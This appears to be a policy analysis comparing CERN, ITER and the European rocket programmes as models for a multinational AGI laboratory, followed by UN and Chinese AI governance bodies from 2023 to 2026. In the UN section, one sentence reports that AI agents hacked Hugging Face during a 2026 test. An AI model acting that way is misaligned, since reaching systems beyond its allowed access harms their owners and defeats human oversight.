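The phrase "CERN for AI" has entered European Union policy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites CERN as a precedent, along with the aircraft maker Airbus. Advocates mention ITER less often, but it is closer to what a global AGI project would look like because its members include the United States, China and Russia.

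### CERN's first ten years

In December 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory at a conference in Lausanne. According to a chronology by Konrad Seifert, the American physicist Isidor Rabi brought in UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, about five months later. Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement in early 1952, and within three months they were drafting a permanent convention and looking for a site. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) opened for signature on 1 July 1953 and took effect on 29 September 1954, four years and nine months after de Broglie's proposal.

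Physicists designed the first accelerators under the provisional agreement, and construction began in May 1954, before the last ratifications. A small accelerator started in 1957. The much larger Proton Synchrotron followed in November 1959 and was the most powerful in the world for a few months. CERN took about ten years from the first proposal to do what its founders wanted.

CERN's best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider, took nearly fourteen years to go from Council approval in December 1994 to its first beam in September 2008. Nine days later, an electrical fault damaged the magnets and stopped the collider for more than a year. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build it, according to the London think tank Chatham House. By 1994 CERN already had a site, voting rules, forty years of experience and the tunnel, so most of this time went on engineering and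 paying for it rather than diplomacy.

### Who pays and who votes

CERN's members pay mainly in money. The *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention* fixed each country's share for 1955 and 1956, and since then members have paid roughly in proportion to national income. The money goes into a common budget, and the laboratory's managers decide what to buy with it.

Each member has one vote on the CERN Council, however much it pays, according to the convention text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1960). A country that falls too far behind on its payments loses its vote, and a country that stays out of an optional programme cannot vote on it. Each member sends two delegates, one for the government and one for the country's scientists. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so small members can outvote Germany, which pays the most. The United States would not have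 accepted this in Intelsat, where it insisted on 61% of the votes.

### Why governments accepted it

Large European countries accepted these terms because they had little to lose. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the twelve founders knew none of them could match the United States or the Soviet Union alone. None had a comparable accelerator, so a country that refused to join could expect to have no first-rate machine.

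The governments that joined CERN also gave up nothing of commercial or military value, and none had to close a company, share a weapon or protect a secret. The convention limits CERN to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character", a phrase that Darryl Wright considers central to why the model works. It also rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

CERN's founders were also an unusually close group. CERN Courier describes them as mostly Western Europeans from a single scientific field, including Nobel laureates who could win over diplomats. It predicts that new global institutes will have a harder time because they must include more varied countries and overcome technological nationalism.

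Countries with no frontier AI company are now in a similar position and might gladly join a shared laboratory. CERN is good evidence that middle-sized countries can agree to pool their resources, but we can infer very little from it about whether a leader such as the United States would join them.

### CERN's competitors

CERN had rivals, so it is a better test than the atomic authority or the Enterprise of whether a treaty body can compete. In August 1952 some of its designers visited Brookhaven, an American laboratory that was planning its own large accelerator. The Americans told them about a new way of focusing the beam, and within months CERN had redesigned the Proton Synchrotron to reach more than twice the energy originally planned. Brookhaven still overtook CERN in 1960, and American laboratories made several of the most important discoveries of that decade.

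CERN was slow to catch up with the United States. It discovered the W and Z particles in 1983. Ten years later the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly built machine that would have been more powerful than CERN's Large Hadron Collider. CERN's members kept funding it, and no other particle physics laboratory has matched it since.

A treaty laboratory can therefore compete, at least over several decades and when its funding is steadier than its rivals'. But CERN could still succeed after twenty years in second place because there would always be more particles to find. It also learned one of its most important techniques by asking a competitor, whereas an AI company would be very unlikely to tell an international laboratory how it trains its best model.

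### ITER: 21 years to an agreement

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun. ITER's doughnut-shaped reactor, called a tokamak, will use magnets to hold a very hot gas, or plasma, in place. ITER's main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for 400 seconds, though it will not generate electricity.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to cooperate on fusion in 1973. The resulting project, INTOR, brought national teams to Vienna two to four times a year but never reached the design phase, according to a history by ITER (2025). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev revived the idea at their Geneva summit in November 1985, where fusion was the last item in their joint statement.

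The next steps were slow. The United States pulled out in 1999 because Congress thought the planned machine was too big, too expensive and technically doubtful, according to *Fusion Energy* (2007), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor. The remaining partners halved the cost to about $5 billion, and the United States came back in 2003. China and South Korea joined the same year, and India joined in December 2005. Europe and Japan both wanted to host the reactor; Europe won, and Japan got the right to name the first director-general as consolation, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014).

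The seven members signed the ITER agreement on 21 November 2006, and it took effect in October 2007. The project had survived an earlier American withdrawal because the remaining members could still build a smaller reactor. The withdrawal showed how much influence a large member gains from being willing to leave.

### Paying in parts

Each ITER member contributes mostly in kind, supplying parts or services instead of money. The European Union, as the host, covers about 45% of construction, and the other six members cover about 9% each. Every member has a procurement office, called a domestic agency, that is legally independent of the central ITER Organization. The agency hires companies to make that member's parts, and the central team in France must assemble them.

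Members wanted to pay in kind because they hoped to learn how to build fusion reactors and create work for their own companies. The US law that authorised membership in 2005 required the country's share of the high-technology parts to be at least proportionate to its payments. It also barred the United States from paying for overruns on other members' parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). Paying in kind made it easier to get Congress's consent but complicated the reactor's construction.

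Several ITER members often make the same part. Six share production of the magnets, according to an *Economist* report relayed in Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*. GAO found in 2007 that all seven would make tiles for the reactor's inner wall, where a one-millimetre mismatch could significantly affect the results.

The steel vacuum vessel had similar problems. Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in 2015, wrote in Nature that Europe was to make seven of the vessel's nine sectors and South Korea two, using different techniques and tolerances. Each change affected other parts and led to more talks between the central team, the agencies and their suppliers. He put the cost so far at tens of millions of euros. South Korea eventually made four sectors and Europe five.

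Paying in kind also makes it difficult to expel a member. CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia is still a full member of ITER, which uses Russian magnet parts. ITER's current director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, told The Economist that no member's contribution was indispensable, but that replacing one could cause delays. Paying in kind might appeal to founders of an AGI coalition who worry about members walking out, but it would be a drawback for those who worry about a hostile partner.

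### Dates and costs

In 2007, ITER's members expected to finish building it in 2016. They have since adopted two new baselines (reference plans for scope, schedule and cost).

| Milestone | Plan in 2007 | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction finished, or first plasma | 2016 | 2025 | No separate first-plasma test |
| Start of research operations | After 2016 | After further assembly | 2034 |
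| Full magnetic energy | – | 2033 | 2036 |
| Start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the full fusion fuel | – | 2035 | 2039 |

The 2025 and 2034 dates refer to different things, so the nine years between them are not a simple measure of delay. The 2025 test would have been brief and at low energy, and workers would then have resumed assembling the machine. In 2034, a more complete reactor is due to begin more than two years of research. The later milestones, which matter more, have slipped by three and four years, according to ITER (2024).

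ITER has not revised the dates since. Its Council supported the new baseline as a "working plan" in 2024 and was still measuring progress against it in June 2026, according to ITER (2026).

By July 2026, workers had placed six of the nine sections of ITER's reactor core, almost half a year ahead of schedule, and the last major part of the core arrived in October, according to Channel 24's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. ITER set that schedule only two years ago, so the early progress is better evidence about its current management than about the project as a whole.

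Even if ITER keeps to this schedule, it will start using its full fuel 54 years after the Geneva summit.

Nobody can say exactly what ITER costs, because each member values its own parts in its own currency and ITER adds them up in an invented unit of account. In one series from the Congressional Research Service, the estimate rises from $18 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in 2014 and about $32 billion now, all in 2023 dollars. In another, it starts at $10 billion and roughly doubles. The American share is clearer. In 2008 the US government expected to pay the equivalent of $2.1 billion to $3.2 billion in 2023 dollars, and it now expects to pay $6.5 billion.

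### Governance or engineering?

GAO's auditors predicted ITER's governance problems in 2007, before construction started. They warned that the members had to reach consensus on critical management decisions and hadn't settled who would pay for overruns. The members had reserved only about 10% of the cost for unexpected expenses, and they had that money only because India joined after they had fixed the price. US officials had reserved about 20% for unexpected expenses on a simpler domestic machine.

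Later reviews found much the same problems. An Indian-led team raised many of these issues in 2011. In 2013 a team under William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that ITER was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". It called the leadership weak and urged the Council to act like a board of directors. The director-general, Osamu Motojima (2013), was asking the Council for more authority at the time. ITER (2014) announced that the Council had unanimously approved reforms in response to all of the Madia team's recommendations.

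Bigot thought the main problem was that nobody had clear authority over the whole project. Some of his senior managers also officially represented their home countries. One of the largest buildings had stood idle since December 2011 because the contracts for its tools were late. He took the job only on condition that he had full authority. He set up a board of central and national managers that met at least monthly to settle disputes, and he asked for a reserve fund he could spend himself.

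Other delays came from building something for the first time. In late 2021, tests found leaks in the thermal shield, which protects the very cold magnets from heat. Stress from bending and welding, together with chlorine left from silver plating, had cracked the cooling pipes. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of them and removed an installed section of the reactor, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026). ITER also switched the inner wall from beryllium to tungsten, which added about $1 billion. The pandemic also closed factories and held up shipping.

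The two causes overlap. ITER's own explanation in 2024 included faults in design, manufacturing and "project culture", as well as overly optimistic plans. A single company might also have ended up with cracked pipes, but it would not have needed seven governments to agree on how to respond.

The order of events suggests that governance and unrealistic planning caused most of ITER's early delay. By 2016, before the pandemic and before anyone found the cracks, the target for finishing the first version of the machine had slipped by nine years. The later milestones have since slipped by only three or four years, mostly for technical reasons. This division is rough because some of the early delay also came from an unfinished design.

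Fusion has been slow for single governments as well. The United States began building the National Ignition Facility, which uses lasers instead of magnets, in 1997. It took until 2022 to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than went directly into the fuel.

### The private fusion companies

When the members signed the ITER agreement, they had few private competitors. By 2024, at least 45 companies were working on commercial fusion. In an industry survey that year, 70% of them expected fusion to supply electricity to the grid by the end of 2035, four years before ITER plans to start using deuterium-tritium fuel.

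Commonwealth Fusion Systems in Massachusetts, one of the most prominent private fusion companies, plans to produce its first plasma by 2027. It is building a smaller and cheaper tokamak with a newer type of superconducting magnet, according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for 'Holy Grail' of Clean Energy*. Another American company, Helion, achieved measurable fusion with deuterium and tritium in February 2026, which Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) describes as a first for a private company.

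The 2027 and 2035 dates are plans, and companies that need investors have reason to be optimistic. A first plasma is also a much easier goal than ITER's. But even if the forecasts are wrong, the companies had the advantage of choosing their magnets recently. ITER's members had agreed years earlier who would make which parts, and any change to the design would have reopened that agreement.

ITER shares its simulation software with private fusion companies and trains people who may go on to work for them, but it isn't trying to beat them to market. In 2024 a US government advisory panel still rated it "absolutely central" to fusion research. This role would not be enough for an AGI project meant to stay ahead of everyone.

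### Would an AI laboratory be more like CERN or ITER?

The answer depends on what the laboratory is for. RAND proposes comparing its five concepts of a "CERN for AI" using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that looks at the pressure an organisation faces from existing rivals, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers. The tool can help show how valuable each concept could be and what would make it hard to coordinate and set up.

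The table compares CERN, ITER and a joint AGI project on the same five forces. The entries are rough judgements and do not come from RAND.

| Pressure from | CERN | ITER | Joint AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rivals | No comparable collider today | Private companies and national projects | Companies that improve their models every few months |
| New entrants | Unlikely, because colliders earn no profit | Many since 2006 | Any company or state with enough compute |
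| Substitutes | Few | Other reactor designs | Commercial models, and free ones |
| Suppliers | Many companies compete for contracts | Its own members, which are hard to replace | A few chip makers |
| Customers | Physicists with nowhere better to go | Members that want expertise | Users who can easily switch |

CERN has thrived in a field where most of these pressures are weak. A joint AGI project would face all five at once, and its rivals would also try to hire its staff.

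Some of ITER's problems would be easier to avoid in AI. Chatham House points out that AI chips and servers are modular, so a laboratory could expand its computing much faster than physicists can build a collider. Members could also contribute compute in kind without much harm, since one country's chips can do roughly the same work as another's. Problems would arise if each member insisted on its own data centre, its own part of the research and its own deputy director. It is safer to follow CERN, whose members pay cash and let a single management spend it.

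Faster construction would not shorten the diplomacy, though. CERN's convention took almost five years to come into force, even though it involved only a dozen friendly countries and nothing commercial was at stake. ITER took 21 years to reach a signed agreement among rivals. If AGI is only a few years away, even five years would be too long, unless the founders began work under a provisional agreement, as CERN's and Intelsat's did.

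A laboratory that only studied AI safety would not have to build the best model, so it could move more slowly. But Chatham House warns that it would depend on AI companies for access to their systems, and might struggle to attract researchers who want to work on the most capable ones.

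## European rockets: one joint programme that failed and one that competed

European governments have twice tried to build a satellite launcher together in competition with the much richer United States. The first rocket, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit. The second, Ariane, came to lead the world's commercial launch market. Many of the same countries paid for both, so the rockets offer an unusually good comparison of two ways to run a joint project. The comparison is imperfect because the Ariane team could learn from Europa's mistakes.

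### Europa: three stages and three governments

Britain proposed the first programme to make use of Blue Streak, a ballistic missile that it cancelled in April 1960 and soon offered as the first stage of a European launcher. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, wanted to salvage some of the money already spent and to show that Britain would be a good partner in the Common Market, which it applied to join in 1961. Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia founded the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), whose convention took effect in February 1964. By then France had vetoed Britain's application, so Britain was paying 39% of the costs of a project that had lost its main political purpose.

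Britain built the first stage, France the second, West Germany the third, and Italy the test satellite. Each government chose and managed the contractors for its own part, and ELDO's secretariat could do little more than check their cost estimates. *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994) repeats an eyewitness account of the 1971 launch from French Guiana. Each stage arrived separately, with engineers from its own country who had written their own software to monitor it.

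The governments divided the work this way partly because rockets had military uses, and each country wanted to decide how much its partners learned. The British stage was also nearly finished, so there seemed little point in handing it to a new central office, and national contracts let work continue before every parliament had ratified the convention. These terms made ELDO acceptable to its members but left nobody in charge of the rocket. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, one of CERN's founders, had warned in 1961 that it would be hard to fit together three stages and a satellite from four countries.

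ELDO launched 11 rockets between 1964 and 1971, according to ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane*, but seven were partial tests. Blue Streak, the first stage, worked well from the start. In August 1967 the French second stage failed to ignite, and four months later it failed to separate from the first. ELDO tried all three stages together for the first time in November 1968. That launch failed, as did the next two and the only launch of an improved version, Europa II, in November 1971.

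Europa's expected cost rose almost fourfold. The founders had planned to spend $196 million over five years. By 1966 ministers had agreed to a ceiling of $626 million, and two years later a working group put the likely total at $710 million to $770 million, according to *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000). Britain threatened to leave in 1966, and its partners kept it in by cutting its share of the cost to 27%. In 1968 Britain refused to pay anything above the ceiling. The members abandoned Europa in 1973.

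### How much was divided control to blame?

Inexperience explains some of these failures. West Germany had almost no space industry in 1961, and its stage did not fly until 1968. Krige and Russo also point out that ELDO closed partly because France had decided to lead a new rocket and partly because the United States dropped a joint project that ELDO was supposed to work on.

ELDO's members tried to fix its management in 1966 by giving the secretariat more control and appointing a director for each version of the rocket, but the launches kept failing. It seems more likely that the reform came too late and left too much with the governments than that management was not the main problem. Two years after the reform, Italy was still proposing that each country pay for overruns on its own territory, and the secretariat had to argue that this would undo the reform.

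Divided control probably did serious harm, but we can't tell from Europa how much, because a single manager would still have had to combine a well-tested British stage with two new ones from less experienced teams.

### Ariane: one country in the lead

France cared more about having a European rocket than its partners did. It had become the third country to reach orbit in 1965, with its own small launcher, Diamant. It also did not trust the United States to launch satellites that would compete with American ones. That suspicion proved justified when the United States insisted on what ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* calls a "draconian non-compete clause" before it would launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite.

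In December 1972 France offered to pay most of the cost of a new launcher and to carry the development risk. In return, it would be the prime contractor and its partners would pay 40%. On the eve of the deciding conference in July 1973, governments had promised only 27% of the money. The ministers reached a deal overnight by combining three projects. France got its rocket, Britain got a maritime communications satellite, and West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American Space Shuttle. ESA's *The origins of Ariane* (2009) explains that each country could have its own project only by supporting the other two.

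| | Europa | Ariane |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributor | Britain, 39% at first | France, about 60% |
| Control of the whole rocket | Weak central secretariat | French space agency, CNES |
| Contracts | Each government managed its own | One prime contractor, with work shared among the participants |
| Cost overruns | Members argued over who would pay | France took on the main risk |
| Participation | Part of joining ELDO | Optional |
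| Result | No satellite in orbit | First flight succeeded in December 1979 |

The ministers also agreed to merge ELDO with ESRO, its sister organisation for space science, to form the European Space Agency (ESA). ESA began work in 1975, although its convention did not take effect until 1980. Ariane could start before either date because ESRO ran it as a special project in the meantime. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, seven years after the French proposal and almost nineteen years after Britain began looking for partners for Blue Streak.

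Optional participation also helped. ESA's members must all pay for its science programme and general budget, but they choose which other programmes to join. The need for unanimity caused problems for the compulsory part. *The Definition of ESA's Scientific Programme for the 1980's* (Russo, 1997) reports that the members never adopted the compulsory budgets for 1978 and 1979 because they could not agree how to adjust their payments for inflation and exchange rates. ESA kept those activities going with provisional monthly funding. Ariane had a separate budget, and only the countries that wanted the rocket paid into it.

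Governments had paid to develop the rocket, but in 1980 CNES and Europe's aerospace firms set up a company, Arianespace, to sell launches. At its height in the 1990s, Arianespace had more than half of the world's commercial launch market.

Ariane benefited from an expensive mistake that the United States, then the market leader, took years to correct. In 1972 President Nixon promised that the Shuttle would fly every week at a very low price, and the United States began to neglect its older rockets. The Shuttle never managed even ten flights in a year, and after the Challenger disaster in 1986 President Reagan took it off the commercial market. Ariane still had to work, and two of its first five flights failed.

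### Geographical return

Ariane's partners expected contracts in exchange for their money. Under ESA's rule of geographical return, or "just return", each country's companies should receive work roughly in proportion to what the country pays into the budget. ESA's members pay in cash and the agency places the contracts, whereas ITER's members supply the parts themselves.

ESRO developed the rule in the 1960s and measured it with a return coefficient:

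return coefficient = share of contracts ÷ share of contributions

In the mid-1960s Italy had a coefficient of about 0.75, meaning that its share of the contracts was about three-quarters of its share of the budget. France had about 2, and Spain and Denmark had 0.3 to 0.4. In effect, the other three were paying to strengthen French industry. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970, while Italy refused to help pay for a pair of satellites that had gone far over budget and gave its companies little work.

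ESRO responded by encouraging companies from several countries to bid together. If two bids were about equally good, it chose the one that brought the members' coefficients closer to 1. Geographical return helps win consent because a minister can tell parliament that the money will come back as orders for domestic companies, even if the rocket is late. It also gives small countries a way into an industry they could not build alone.

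The rule costs money because a contractor can't always choose the cheapest or best supplier. It may have to split a job between two factories, or train a new company to do what an existing one already does well. Nobody has built the same rocket without the rule, so the extra cost is hard to estimate. In 1968 European officials admitted that their launchers cost more than twice as much to produce as American ones, but small orders and inexperience must have accounted for much of the difference.

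Sharing out the work also makes a design harder to change, because governments may have to negotiate a decision that engineers in one company might make in a week. When ELDO looked for $45 million of savings in 1968, almost $30 million of the cuts fell on Italy's test satellite and the tracking equipment, much of it Belgian. Italy demanded similar work elsewhere. France and West Germany eventually offered it the contract for a motor on Symphonie, a satellite that wasn't an ELDO project, provided that its bid was competitive.

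Geographical return would be even harder to apply in an AGI coalition. Much of the budget would go on chips from a few suppliers, so most members could not get their money back in contracts. They would need something else in return, such as a guaranteed share of the computing power or cheap access to the finished model. That might be better for the project, since members would then have a reason to want the best chips rather than ones made at home.

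### Ariane 6 and SpaceX

European ministers approved Ariane 6 in December 2014 and planned to launch it in 2020, but it did not fly until July 2024. A year after the approval, the American company SpaceX landed the first stage of a Falcon 9 after an orbital launch. SpaceX began reusing first stages in 2017, while Ariane 6 discards its first stage on every flight.

Ariane 6 flew four times in 2025, always for public customers such as the French defence ministry and the European Commission, according to Antena 3's *Racheta Ariane 6 va fi lansată într-o misiune pentru Amazon în februarie* (2026). SpaceX launched Falcon 9 more than 160 times that year, mostly to carry its own Starlink internet satellites.

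In January 2026, Ariane 6's manufacturer aimed for seven or eight flights that year and ten in 2027, according to MeteoWeb's *Spazio, ArianeGroup raddoppierà i lanci nel 2026* (2026). A turbopump fault then limited the year to six flights, as SatNews' *Ariane 6 Turbopump Anomaly Delays Launch Cadence* (2026) reported in September. The rocket made its tenth flight overall on 24 November, and its sixth of 2026 is due on 17 December. In *Arianespace Completes 10th Ariane 6 Flight With Next Expected on 17 December* (2026), Parsonson expects that flight to be the last this year.

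Ariane 6 is closer to Falcon 9 in advertised price than in launch rate. SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for about $70 million in 2024. Ariane 6's planners aimed for about €70 million for the smaller version and €115 million for the larger one, which can carry more than a Falcon 9 can when SpaceX recovers its first stage. But European governments agreed in 2023 to support Ariane 6 with up to €340 million a year. If it flies ten times a year, that is up to €34 million per launch on top of what the customer pays.

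Ariane 6 still had about 30 launches on order at the start of 2026, 18 of them for Amazon. Amazon also buys launches from SpaceX, but it has reason not to depend on SpaceX because it is building a rival to SpaceX's Starlink. European governments want a rocket that no foreign country can deny them. Customers might buy an AI system some way behind the frontier for similar reasons, especially governments that remember how the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Their purchases could keep a joint project running, but would not put it ahead of its competitors.

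The delay alone is weak evidence that joint ownership made Europe fall behind, because two American companies were just as late. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan and Blue Origin's New Glenn were supposed to fly by about 2020, but first flew in 2024 and 2025. SpaceX has outpaced private companies as well as Europe. Geographical return probably made it harder to switch to a reusable design, since a rocket that flies many times needs fewer new stages, which leaves less work to share out. But Arianespace also had few launches a year over which to spread the cost of developing a reusable rocket, and that would have been true under any owner.

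### Buying launches instead of designing rockets

European governments have started to rely more on competition. In 2025 ESA chose five young companies for its European Launcher Challenge, and that November its members promised the programme more than €900 million. ESA will buy launches from the companies and help pay for larger rockets, but it will not design the rockets or divide the work among members in advance. Most of the money came from the countries where the companies are based. Contributions are therefore still tied to work at home, but each government can back a company it believes in.

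ESA has proposed a €9 billion programme to launch European astronauts on Ariane 6 by 2036, which might need a second launch pad, according to Parsonson (2026), in *European Crew Launch Capability Could Require Second Ariane 6 Launch Pad*. ESA's members have not agreed to pay for the programme.

For an AGI coalition, Ariane is more encouraging than ITER. Several governments shared the cost of a difficult technology, gave one government the technical lead and took a large part of the market from American competitors. They did not need American consent, and American restrictions gave them a reason to start. But the other members must accept a dominant partner, as Intelsat's did, and the leader must be willing to pay more than half the cost.

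Ariane's founders also had time. Their rocket used fairly conventional technology and was still competitive when it arrived after more than six years of development. By the time SpaceX began reusing its rockets, Europe had committed to a design that could not match them, and it is still flying that design almost ten years later. An AGI coalition that fixed its technical plan and division of work in a founding agreement could fall behind in the same way, and much sooner.

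## The UN's AI bodies and China's rival organisation, 2023 to 2026

Governments have also begun to set up international bodies for AI itself. Since 2023 the UN has created an advisory body, a scientific panel and an annual conference, and China has founded a separate organisation in Shanghai. None of them builds AI or controls anyone else's, so we can't learn from them whether an international developer could keep up with companies. But they do show how long governments now take to agree on something much easier than a joint AGI project.

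### From an advisory body to a scientific panel

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced a High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023. He did not need a vote because the body was only advisory. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. They published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

The report made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. The members discussed an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce but did not recommend one, though they thought states might need it later if the risks became more serious. Bostrom doubted that these modest proposals would soon grow into anything like the IAEA.

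On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. In it, member states decided to create two of the recommended bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but left the details for later.

Settling those details took another eleven months. Spain and Costa Rica led several months of talks in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. By 17 July 2025 negotiators had reached the fourth revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). The final four-page resolution passed without a vote on 26 August.

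Guterres then recommended 40 experts for the Panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, had requested the recorded vote. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no. America's European allies voted in favour, Newsday reported.

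The Assembly could overrule the United States because the Panel needed 40 people willing to read and assess research, not American chips, laboratories or money. An AGI project could win a vote by the same margin and still lack the chips, laboratories and money it needed.

Ukraine, one of the countries that abstained, supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped run a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. A member with divided loyalties can do limited harm on a panel that publishes its findings, but a joint AGI laboratory would have to keep its model weights secret, so the dispute there would be over whether to let that person into the building.

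### What the Panel and the Dialogue can do

The Panel's job is to summarise existing research. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires it to publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and allows it to publish shorter briefs when it thinks they are necessary. The Panel can therefore warn that a type of model is dangerous, but it cannot tell governments how to respond. The resolution gives it no right to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's data.

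The panel's members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. American and Chinese nationals can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats, although companies in those two countries build most frontier AI. The rule is sensible for a panel whose reports need to be trusted in every region, but a developer that hired researchers this way would have to turn away most of the people who know how to do the work.

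The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts up to two days. The Assembly scheduled the first full meeting for Geneva in 2026, alongside an existing UN conference on AI, and the second for New York in 2027. El Salvador and Estonia were the first co-chairs. The formal outcome of each Dialogue is a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The co-chairs of the New York meeting must also consult governments and look for "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance.

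Neither body received its own budget. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to support them "within existing resources and mandates", and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. That may be enough for reports and meetings, but this arrangement could not grow into a way to raise the billions of dollars a frontier training run may cost.

The resolution also restricts both bodies to non-military AI. This probably made the resolution easier to pass, but a UN project to build AGI could not adopt the same limit, because nobody can separate the military uses of a general AI model from its civilian ones.

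Both bodies could also be temporary. The Assembly may decide whether to continue their mandates when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that starts in September 2027.

The Panel has at least worked quickly, releasing a brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control on 21 September 2026, seven months after its appointment. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), the Panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test that summer. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the Panel. The Panel probably needs their help, since companies have unpublished knowledge about their models, but those invited are free to decline.

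### The leaders' call of September 2026

On the day the brief came out, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement at the UN, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were 22 leaders, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and they represented 20 countries and the European Commission. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

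The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

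Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). It would oversee AI built by others, and even then its powers might be limited. If it called states together when a model crossed a threshold, they would still have to agree on what to do. Hindustan Times pointed out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds.

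The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed. India did not sign either, according to the Indian Express opinion column *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. The text stayed open for others to endorse.

Most of the signatories could do little to a company that ignored them except restrict its sales in their own markets. The Netherlands is an exception because ASML is based there. The European Commission also has leverage because it helps enforce the rules for a very large market. Such a coalition might therefore be able to press for testing, but it lacks the companies, and probably the compute, to build its own frontier model.

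Some campaigners thought the leaders were taking the wrong approach. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, similarly asked every country to license AI companies and shut out those that failed to meet basic safety requirements.

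Both proposals avoid the delay of a treaty. But they depend heavily on the few governments that host frontier companies, and those governments did not sign even a non-binding statement.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

In November Guterres asked countries to develop a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks within a year, so that humanity would keep control of the technology, according to Euronews. His term ends before that deadline, on 31 December 2026, and he gave his farewell address to world leaders in September.

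The deadline falls in November 2027, soon after the start of the session in which the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact. This gives diplomats an obvious occasion to adopt something. But they recently took eleven months to get from a decision in principle to the terms of reference for one panel and one conference, neither of which can impose obligations. A framework with real oversight would need rules on who inspects whom, and it would have little effect without the United States and China.

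Governments could meet the deadline by agreeing on general principles, as the UN has done for cyberspace. The column in The Indian Express treats that process as both a model and a warning. A group of government experts first met in 2004, and in 2015 it produced eleven norms of responsible behaviour, which the General Assembly later endorsed. The norms remain voluntary, and attackers still target critical infrastructure. The columnist wants the UN's AI bodies to have deadlines measured in months and a few binding rules from the start, such as independent tests for models above an agreed compute threshold.

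### China's organisation

China founded its AI organisation outside the UN and in less than half the time. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026.

Besides China, the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with many African and Asian countries. None had formally announced before the ceremony that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that another eight countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July. That brought the total to 37.

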